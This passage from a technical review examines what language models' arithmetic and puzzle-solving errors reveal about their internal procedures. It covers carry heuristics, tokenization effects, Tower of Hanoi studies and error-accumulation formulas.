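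The researchers tested this with five sets of 100 sums, using models that write one digit per token. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right. The results for the two Gemma 2 models come from another version of the paper.

| Carries | Example | Heuristic | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
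| Units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens to hundreds only | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Units to tens to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 68% | 94% |
| None, but tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the mistakes are in the last two rows, where the heuristic does not determine the answer. A procedure that made mistakes equally often on every kind of sum would have spread them over all five rows. The pattern is good evidence about where these models have difficulty.

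However, the accuracies themselves don't fit the heuristic. In the last two rows, the tens digits add up to 9, so the heuristic can't distinguish sums with a carry from sums without one. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would score 70% on the sums with a carry and 30% on those without. Whatever the rate, the two scores should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral 7B, 167% for Gemma 7B, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. With 100 sums in each row, chance would typically move the total by no more than about 7 points.

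All four models must therefore have used some information from the units column. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to add a carry when it is unsure. That would explain why it did better on one set than the other, but not why it scored well above 50% on both. The strict heuristic is wrong for these models, but the results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the models are less reliable when a carry has to pass through a column than when it starts in the next column.

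Llama 3 8B got at least 99% of the hundreds digits right in every set. It outputs a three-digit answer as a single token, so it doesn't have to output the hundreds digit before the others. To make it output two tokens, the researchers used six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds to the thousands. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply.

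The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry straight from the hundreds, and 48% of sums like the one above. The heuristic predicts the last figure well, but it doesn't predict the fall from 79% to 67%, which may partly be chance. The experiment also had no sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 without a carry. A model that tended to leave out carries would have done badly on the same sums as Llama 3.

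### How accurate should the heuristic be?

Baeumel and colleagues also compare the heuristic's overall accuracy with the models'. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the heuristic has to guess only when the total is 9. They calculate that it should get the first digit right

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

of the time. But this treats all 19 totals as equally common. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9. With random digits, a total of 9 has a probability of 10%, so the heuristic should be right 95% of the time.

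On 5,000 random sums of two three-digit numbers, Gemma 7B got the first digit right 97.1% of the time, or 98.0% with a worked example in the prompt. Mistral 7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The first version of the paper describes these results as matching the predicted 97.4% almost exactly. If the prediction is 95%, three of the four scores are too high, since chance would typically move a score on 5,000 sums by only 0.3 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8% and 99.2%, too high for either prediction.

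The published version calls the heuristic an upper bound on the models' performance. If so, a model can do worse than the heuristic by making other mistakes too, but it can't do better. Of the four models, only Gemma 2 2B scores below 95% on both tests, with 92.2% and 94.6%.

With more numbers to add, a column can receive larger carries and the heuristic must guess more often. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the carry from the units could be 0 to 3, so the heuristic must guess between a carry of 2 and a carry of 3 into the hundreds column. The true carry is 3, and the answer is 901. For four numbers, the paper predicts an accuracy of 87.8%, again by treating all totals as equally common. With random digits, the heuristic must guess for 30% of sums, so the prediction should be 85%.

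Each extra number, up to ten, lowers the heuristic's accuracy by five percentage points, to 55% for ten numbers. The models' accuracy also fell, and with eight or more numbers it was lower than the heuristic's. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such long sums in training.

Interventions inside Gemma 2 9B support the claim that the model takes the next column into account, although *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that carries are probably processed mostly outside the neurons that produce each digit.

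### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe a procedure that makes mistakes in the same places but uses all the columns. For the column that the model is about to write, they define the carry potential as

(sum of the next column's digits) / 10 + (sum of the following column's digits) / 100 + …

Rounding the carry potential down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the carry potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with an error that follows a bell curve, then rounds the estimate down. If the true value is 1.02, an estimate only 0.03 too low would round down to 0, but if it is 1.5, the estimate would have to be more than 0.5 too low.

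They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. As they predicted, its errors clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. This account assumes that the model adds the digits within each column correctly, which they checked separately.

The estimate is a magnitude, but it affects only the carry. A mistake in it therefore changes one digit by 1, at least until the model writes the digits that follow. In the example from Levy and Geva, such a mistake could produce the wrong answer 823 but not 633.

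A noisy estimate would also explain why Baeumel and colleagues' models did better than the lookahead heuristic. If the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the digits are random, a rough calculation gives an accuracy of 69% when a carry passes through the tens column, 76% when the tens digits add up to 9 without a carry, and between 97% and 100% on the other three sets. Gemma 2 2B scored 68%, 75% and between 96% and 99%.

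This is a close match for a model with one adjustable number, but it is less impressive because we chose that number after seeing the scores. The model also can't explain Gemma 2 9B's scores of 94% and 80% on the two difficult sets unless we add a second adjustable number for a tendency to overestimate the carry.

The two procedures give different predictions for some sums, so an outsider could test them without looking inside the network. The table shows how often each would get the hundreds digit wrong, with the same noise as before.

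| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Lookahead heuristic | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 151 + 251 = 402 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |
| 250 + 140 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |

A few hundred sums of each kind would be enough. If the model made many mistakes on sums like 151 + 251, it couldn't be using the lookahead heuristic. If it made as many mistakes on sums like 250 + 140 as on sums like 147 + 255, that would be evidence against the noisy estimate.

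Calling an error "noise" can be misleading, because it means only that the candidate procedure doesn't predict the error. A network with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so errors that look random across many sums may depend on particular digits in a way that nobody has described.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) extended the study of errors to larger commercial models. They gave each model 100 sums of two random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually calculated the sum with a short program, and it made errors when it didn't use the program or when it miscopied the result.

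They found two common types of error.

The researchers look at the first wrong digit from the left. They count a close-carry error if that digit is 1 too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is 1 too low and that column totals 10. The totals include any carry into the column. For 11 + 19 = 30, any two-digit answer beginning with 2 would count.

In a **misalignment error**, the model appears to shift one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number left by one place gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. The researchers tried shifts of up to ten places and required the first six digits to match.

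The table shows how many of each model's errors were of either type and how many digits its tokens contain. The token sizes for Claude and Gemini are inferred from the token counts that the companies' software reports.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
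| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Chance can't explain this. About 19% of columns total 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits to the left of such a column counts as a close-carry error, so a wrong digit chosen at random would be one about 2% of the time. Bie and colleagues calculate that a random answer would count as misaligned about 0.002% of the time.

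Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignment errors. These models may do equally well on an ordinary addition test but fail in different ways, so we shouldn't expect one explanation to cover all three.

### What the two types of error suggest

A misalignment error is evidence that the model can add, because to get the first six digits of a shifted sum right, it has to combine the digits of both numbers correctly after putting them in the wrong columns. This supports the view that failures can come from faulty execution. In this case, the auxiliary assumption that the model lined up the digits correctly was false.

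The exception is a shift of six places or more, where the first six digits of the shifted sum are usually those of one of the numbers. A model that started by copying that number would be counted too, unless its answer was an exact copy. This probably affects few errors in most models, because the most common shift was one place for the Gemini and Gemma models and three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1.

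Close-carry errors point to a problem with carries, but they don't show which problem. The lookahead heuristic guesses only when the digits in the next column add up to 9. A close-carry error can also happen when the digits add up to 10, or when they add up to 8 and the column receives a carry. These cases make up nearly half of all columns that total 9 or 10, and the heuristic always gets the carry right in them, whereas a noisy estimate would sometimes get it wrong. Separating the close-carry errors by digit sum would therefore help distinguish the two procedures without new answers from the models.

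Bie and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes on different close carries are independent. If they are, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 46% when *p* is 5% and *n* is 15. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and chose *p* to match each model's error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake.

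The counts were often roughly what independent mistakes would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to make a mistake on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the answer.

This evidence counts against a fixed bug of the kind Brown and Burton found in children. A pupil who always carries when a column totals 9 will go wrong at the first such column. The evidence doesn't distinguish the lookahead heuristic from a noisy estimate, because the heuristic also guesses at random.

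Many of the errors fit neither type, including 37% of GPT-5's and 44% of Gemma 3 27B's. Bie and colleagues found that in some of these cases the model's answer was much longer than the correct one. Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* gives another example, in which a language model asked for 9627541239 + 2928938366 answered 12556479065 instead of 12556479605. The hundreds and tens digits are swapped, and a wrong carry can't turn a 6 into a 0.

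### Tokens as a rival explanation

The way models split numbers into tokens can explain many misalignment errors. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that splits its input, takes three digits at a time from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in the first number and 12,300,000 in the second. *IGC* (2025), which describes the same scheme in Llama 3.1 8B, points out that a digit's place value depends on the length of the number. When a model reads the first token, it hasn't yet processed the later tokens that determine the first one's value.

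GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 use tokens of up to three digits, so a number whose length is a multiple of three splits evenly into three-digit tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate at these lengths than at the lengths in between, particularly for long numbers. The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell with the same period of three. Bie and colleagues found no such period in the three models with one digit per token. No version of the column method depends on whether a number has 60 digits or 61, which suggests that the pattern comes from the encoding.

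Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models with one digit per token made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that mixing token lengths undoes some of the benefit.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, changed how the numbers in addition problems were encoded without changing the sums. They added commas, so that the model received 1,234,567 instead of 1234567. The commas force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right, so the groups in the two numbers being added line up by place value. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

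The sums were the same with and without commas, so most of these errors can't mean that the models lacked a procedure for adding. The disputes about analogies and other number bases needed this kind of matched control. Singh and Strouse also found that errors made with the usual tokens followed stereotyped patterns, which they take as evidence that the models calculate systematically rather than approximately. The effect of the commas shows that at least some of this regularity comes from how the numbers are split into tokens.

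### Errors that keep a digit odd or even

Carry errors seem less important in multiplication, at least in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems using numbers of up to four digits. In Qwen3.5-2B, errors did not cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and the noisy-estimate model fitted the error rates worse than a flat line did. Bolton and colleagues suggest this is because multiplication requires several partial products, whose carries mix together.

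Errors in the tens digit followed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got that digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even. Four of the nine possible wrong digits meet this condition, so picking one of the nine at random would give 44.4%.

A carry that is off by 1 always changes a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even), so such errors can't explain the pattern. Bolton and colleagues think the model encodes a number's parity more robustly than the exact digit, and they propose to test this by looking inside the network.

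Three-quarters of the products in the problems end in an even digit, and the model wrote even units digits more often than odd ones. Corrected for this imbalance, the rate expected by chance for the units digit was 79.1%, and the observed 89.8% was only modestly higher. For the tens digit, the same correction left the expected rate at about 44%. In the highest columns of the longest products, most of the wrong digits were off by 1, as we would expect from carry errors.

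So a single model's errors can suggest its encoding in one column and its carries in another. The pattern also varied between models. The rate for the tens digit was 69.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but no higher than chance for Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma and Qwen both use one token per digit, so that tokenization alone doesn't produce the pattern. Llama and Gemma answered far fewer problems correctly, which may have hidden any pattern they had.

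Accuracy did not predict how strong the pattern was either. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% of the problems right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%, but the pattern was much stronger in Qwen3.5-2B.

### When the model writes out its working

All these studies asked for the answer directly. A model that writes out its working may add the columns one by one, so it doesn't need to anticipate a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on written-out addition, with separate sets of sums for different kinds of carry. Sums in which a carry passes through every column were the easiest, with accuracies between 96.8% and 100%, although they would be hard for a model using the lookahead heuristic.

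The hardest sums were those whose digits suggest a chain of carries but don't form a long one. The three versions scored between 65.6% and 73.8% on these. They may have responded to digits that look like a carry instead of working the carry out. But the sums with long chains were less varied than the others, which may have made them easier.

To work out how the model adds from its wrong answers, a researcher would need to collect errors separately for when it answers directly and when it writes out its working, since it may use a different procedure for each.

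## Does the fall in accuracy with problem size reveal the procedure?

Language models make more mistakes on longer problems. A model that relies on remembered examples should fail on problems longer than those it has seen. But a model that uses the correct method and occasionally slips should also do worse on longer problems, because it has more chances to slip. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the measured falls in accuracy.

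### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that accuracy falls with problem size because the models lack an algorithm for the task. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without using two neighbours.

To measure difficulty, they drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every value and an arrow from each value to the ones calculated from it. A simplified graph for 7 × 49 has nine nodes. Three are the digits 7, 4 and 9. The others are 7 × 9 = 63, its units digit 3, its carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28, 28 + 6 = 34 and the answer, 343. The longest path from a digit to the answer has four arrows (9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343), so the graph's reasoning depth is 4. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives the average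 parallelism, here 2.25, which roughly measures how many values the solver has to handle at the same time.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) reports that ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell almost to zero on the largest problems. The paper represents each multiplication as a graph of computation steps, and accuracy was lower when the graph's average parallelism (the number of steps divided by the length of the longest chain of dependent steps) was higher. The graph describes long multiplication, so it measures difficulty only for a model that uses that method.

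The models might have lacked practice, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. Training it for much longer, at a cost of about $50,000, didn't help with the larger problems.

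The sudden drop in accuracy at the edge of the training sizes is better evidence for their view than the gradual fall in the untrained models. Someone who does long multiplication with occasional slips should do slightly worse on four-digit numbers than on three-digit ones, whichever size she practised on.

### Signs of pattern matching

Dziri and colleagues then counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared in the training data. These calculations had appeared significantly more often for problems the fine-tuned model answered correctly. They conclude that the model matches parts of a problem to parts it has seen. But problems with many zeros and ones, for example, might have common parts and also be easy by any method. Comparing equally easy problems whose parts differ in frequency would be more convincing.

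They also worked out which digits of a product a model could guess without doing the whole calculation. The first digit is strongly related to the first digits of the two numbers, and the last digit depends only on their last digits. The models learned both patterns. The second pattern isn't evidence against long multiplication, which gets the last digit the same way.

The written steps are more informative. Suppose a model is calculating 7 × 49 and has wrongly written a carry of 5. If it then writes 28 + 5 = 33, it has made a propagation error, a correct calculation on a wrong value. If it writes 28 + 5 = 34, it has made what Dziri and colleagues call a restoration error, because 34 is the right value but not the sum of 28 and 5. We would expect propagation errors from anyone who makes one slip and carries on. Restoration errors suggest that the model got the value in some other way.

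When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size left out of its training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after written steps with at least one error. So in most of these cases, the model can't have got its answer by carrying out the steps exactly as written.

*Faith and Fate* offers a second explanation for the fall in accuracy, one that doesn't require pattern matching. If a transformer runs the right algorithm but has a small, independent chance of an error at each step, its accuracy shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

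### Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The team used puzzles whose size they could adjust without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. She can move only one disk at a time and never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, she moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

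The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both fell to about zero accuracy on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around seven or eight disks.

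Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop a general method. They give three further pieces of evidence:

- **Supplying the algorithm barely helped.** When the prompt contained the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks.
- **The first mistake came at inconsistent points.** Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.
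- **The length of the solution didn't predict difficulty across puzzles.** Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11.

The second point is stronger than it looks, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire solution for ten. To move twelve disks to the third peg, the solver first moves eleven to the second, and to do that she first moves ten to the third. A model running the recursive procedure would therefore make the same first 50 moves in both puzzles.

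A constant error rate would still produce some early failures. If the first mistake comes after 100 moves on average, it comes within the first 50 in about 39% of attempts. To make this a proper invariance test, we could ask for only the first 100 moves with ten, twelve and fourteen disks, many times each. The correct moves would be the same, so a difference in accuracy would show that the model's procedure depends on the number of disks in a way that the algorithm doesn't.

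### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus.

The original river puzzles included some with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Every answer to these counted as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. The models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, so the main result for this puzzle doesn't depend on the unsolvable puzzles.

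Lawsen also argues that models ran out of tokens or chose to stop. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He estimates ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve disks, but the failures began at seven or eight. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge their limits. Stopping early doesn't explain the illegal moves, however. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40 or 50 of 255.

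Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. A correct program is good evidence that the model has learned the procedure, but the program may have appeared many times in its training data, and writing it doesn't require tracking the disks' positions.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and one unlucky pick can ruin a long answer. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with ordinary sampling.

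This shows that sampling isn't the main cause, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the algorithm, because errors inside the network remain when we remove the randomness in the output. The puzzle with eight disks also starts from the same position every time, so a model that always picks the most probable token gives essentially the same answer on every run, and the experiment is close to a single trial at each size.

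There is also a problem with the checkers puzzle, which Shojaee and colleagues added to show that supplying an algorithm doesn't help in general. Their algorithm tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution. This is a harder test than carrying out a fixed list of steps.

### One move at a time

Later experiments separate choosing a move from keeping track of a long series of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), for example, split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had separate runs of a language model vote on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. The system also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. It completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake.

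So a language model can make individual moves reliably enough. It's less clear what this shows about a model working alone, because the surrounding program kept the moves in order, which may be the hard part for a single model.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that models' errors tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote removes many of them. If a model consistently followed a wrong rule, its attempts would agree on the wrong answer, and voting wouldn't help. A researcher can therefore use repeated attempts to distinguish a consistent bug from an occasional slip without knowing what either consists of.

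*LEAD* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the best strategy and requires the model to write the position of the pieces after every move. The researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the new position incorrectly, which an accuracy score would not distinguish.

Newer models still get worse on larger problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 and found that the average pass rate fell at every increase in difficulty. It fell most steeply where problems began to require consistency over several steps.

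### Independent errors don't fit

If slips are independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy after *t* steps is *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell much faster than this. The model was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If we take that to mean 95%, it should have solved the puzzle with eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66), but its accuracy there was close to zero.

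We can rule out independent slips at a constant rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from *p*ᵗ, the accuracy such slips would produce, but finds that accuracy per step isn't constant over long tasks and that models may correct their own mistakes. *seqBench* (2025) reports that problem length affects accuracy even on early steps. For example, a mistake at step 5 was much more likely in a problem with 80 steps than in one with 20.

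But a fixed error rate is only the simplest way for a model to make mistakes while running the right algorithm. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that an error at one position makes errors at others more likely. In repetitive tasks, it found that accuracy typically dropped steeply at lengths between 10 and 300 tokens, far less text than the models can read. If errors at different positions are independent, the paper's model of errors gives the same exponential curve as a fixed error rate.

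### Errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli give a more detailed account of how the right algorithm could fail on long problems. They imagine an ideal transformer that always solves the task, and assume that the language model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters. At each step the copy computes a vector that differs a little from the ideal transformer's, and they call the difference the error vector.

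Their formula follows from three more assumptions:

1. The model writes a wrong token when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold, τ. One wrong token spoils the answer, so only the largest error vector produced during the answer matters.
2. The largest error vector can point in *q* directions, where *q* is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. Across different problems, its size in each direction follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance *v*.
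3. The variance grows with the length of the problem, *c*, as *v* = σ²*c*^(2α), where σ measures how noisy the model is.

The third comes from how attention works. At each step, the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. If each of *c* tokens contributes a small error in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to *c* and its variance in proportion to *c*², so α = 1. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the variance grows in proportion to *c*, so α = ½. Raju and Netrapalli choose α = 1 because the digits in a long sum repeat and could cause the same error each time.

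The accuracy is the probability that the largest error vector stays within the threshold. With two directions, this is a standard result for bell curves:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−τ² / 2*v*).

They define *r* = *q*σ²/τ². With *q* = 2 and α = 1, τ²/2*v* becomes 1/(*rc*²), so

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)).

The quantity *rc*² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold. When it is much less than 1, errors almost never reach the threshold. For any number of directions, the formula is

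accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q* / (2*rc*^(2α))) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, both available in standard software.

The table compares the accuracy for *q* = 2, α = 1 and *r* = 0.0001 with the accuracy under independent errors, chosen so that the two match at length 100.

| Length | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
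| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Short and long problems distinguish the two accounts. On 50 problems of length 20, the threshold formula predicts no mistakes, while independent errors would produce about four or five, and none only about 1% of the time. But a researcher who tested only lengths 100 and 1,000 would see no difference.

At very large lengths the formula becomes a power law, with accuracy proportional to *c*^(−α*q*). The main text of Raju and Netrapalli's paper gives the exponent as −2α*q*, but the expansion in its appendix gives the correct exponent, −α*q*. With the numbers above, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces accuracy from 1.0% to 0.25%, a factor of 4 (2²). The exponent in the main text would give a factor of 16 (2⁴).

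The formula also produces a collapse in accuracy like the one in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose again that a model solves five disks 95% of the time, and that length is the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Threshold formula (*q* = 2) | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 52% | 90% |
| 7 | 127 | 16% | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 4% | 66% |

This illustration is not fitted to Shojaee and colleagues' data, but it shows that a model can go from nearly perfect to nearly useless over three extra disks without changing its procedure. It doesn't explain why a model would fail at an earlier move with twelve disks than with ten, since the prompts and opening moves are almost the same.

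### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying by one number and adding another, the list problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers.

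Several prompts included the algorithm, to rule out a lack of knowledge as the cause of the fall in accuracy. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle always had ten disks, with shuffled labels, and the model had to write the first *c* moves. The algorithm for finding which disk to move is to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. For example, move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew.

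The formula fitted nearly all the results well with two adjustable numbers for each model and task. In list reversal, it overestimated Gemini Flash's accuracy on short lists. It failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length.

Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. To check, they gave the model a fixed procedure for turning two numbers into a third, without mentioning addition. With this procedure, the formula fitted. This is good evidence for their explanation, so an irregular curve can suggest that the model doesn't stick to one procedure.

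The parameters are harder to interpret than the fits suggest. If *q* is the number of plausible directions for an error, it should depend mostly on the task. But on repeated multiplying and adding, it was 13.9 for Gemini Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Gemini Pro. For Gemini Pro on addition by the prescribed method, it was 0.56, although an error must have at least one possible direction.

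The data also don't determine how errors accumulate. An α of ½ fitted the data as well as an α of 1, and the best average fit was at 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli prefer 1 because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret.

Their most direct evidence that errors come from attention is a multiplication experiment. They asked Gemini Flash to turn each number into a polynomial first, so that every digit had a label for its place, such as *x*³ for the thousands. Gemini Flash then did better than Gemini Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels resemble the commas that helped GPT-4 line up digits. But this prompt also changed the steps, so better attention may not account for the whole gain.

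### Different procedures with the same curve

A smooth decline in accuracy cannot, on its own, distinguish a wrong algorithm from a right one run with noise. The lookahead heuristic for addition, which guesses a carry when the next column's digits add up to 9, shows this. With random digits, it has about a 5% chance of guessing wrong in each column except the units. It therefore gets a sum of two *n*-digit numbers right with a probability of about 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which is 63% for ten digits, 38% for twenty and 14% for forty.

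Another model might use the ordinary column method but get each carry into a new column wrong 5% of the time. Its accuracy would also be 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, so no amount of data on accuracy and length could distinguish the two.

We can separate the heuristic from the noisy column method by holding the length fixed and changing the digits. On forty-digit sums in which no column's digits add up to 9, the heuristic is always right, while the noisy column method still gets only 14% right. Errors beside close carries also help separate the two.

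The threshold formula has a similar problem. We can also describe it without noise, by giving each problem its own length beyond which the model fails. With the numbers in the first table above, that length would be under about 120 for half of all problems. A model that could keep track of only a limited amount, with the limit varying from problem to problem, would produce the same curve. It wouldn't be running the full algorithm, just as a bracket network that stops counting at a depth of 50 isn't a true depth tracker.

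An accuracy curve can rule out a specific proposal, such as independent errors at a constant rate. A good fit is much weaker evidence for the noisy algorithm, and Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with few alternatives.

### Which programs work at any length

The drop in accuracy that Dziri and colleagues found at the edge of GPT-3's training sizes is a failure of length generalisation, the ability to solve problems longer than any in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues predict when transformers will have this ability using RASP-L, a programming language whose operations resemble those that a transformer can easily learn. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

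*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports experiments in which transformers generalised well when counting, sorting, finding the most common item, or copying a sequence without repeats. They struggled with addition, copying a sequence that has repeats, and parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s).

The two copying tasks show how this can reveal a procedure. A network could copy "d a c b" by finding the letter it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows. This works at any length as long as no letter repeats. In "d a c a b", an *a* could be followed by either *c* or *b*, so the network must also track its position. If a network copies long sequences without repeats but fails on equally long ones with repeats, that is evidence that it uses the lookup.

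Failure to generalise to longer inputs is weaker evidence that a network has no algorithm. A network might learn a correct method that depends on the position numbers it saw in training, then fail on longer inputs because they contain positions it has not seen. Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to train transformers from scratch that generalised strongly on addition and parity. *Looped Transformers* got better generalisation by letting a network repeat its layers more times on longer problems. So when a standard transformer fails on longer sums, the cause may be the way it was built or trained.

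*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) supports this for multiplication. Standard training didn't encourage a transformer to connect distant digits, but a network trained with a different method learned the necessary connections. The conjecture is also a limited guide to what a network has learned. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that even when a short program for a task exists, a large transformer may not learn it easily.

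### Counting tokens as effort

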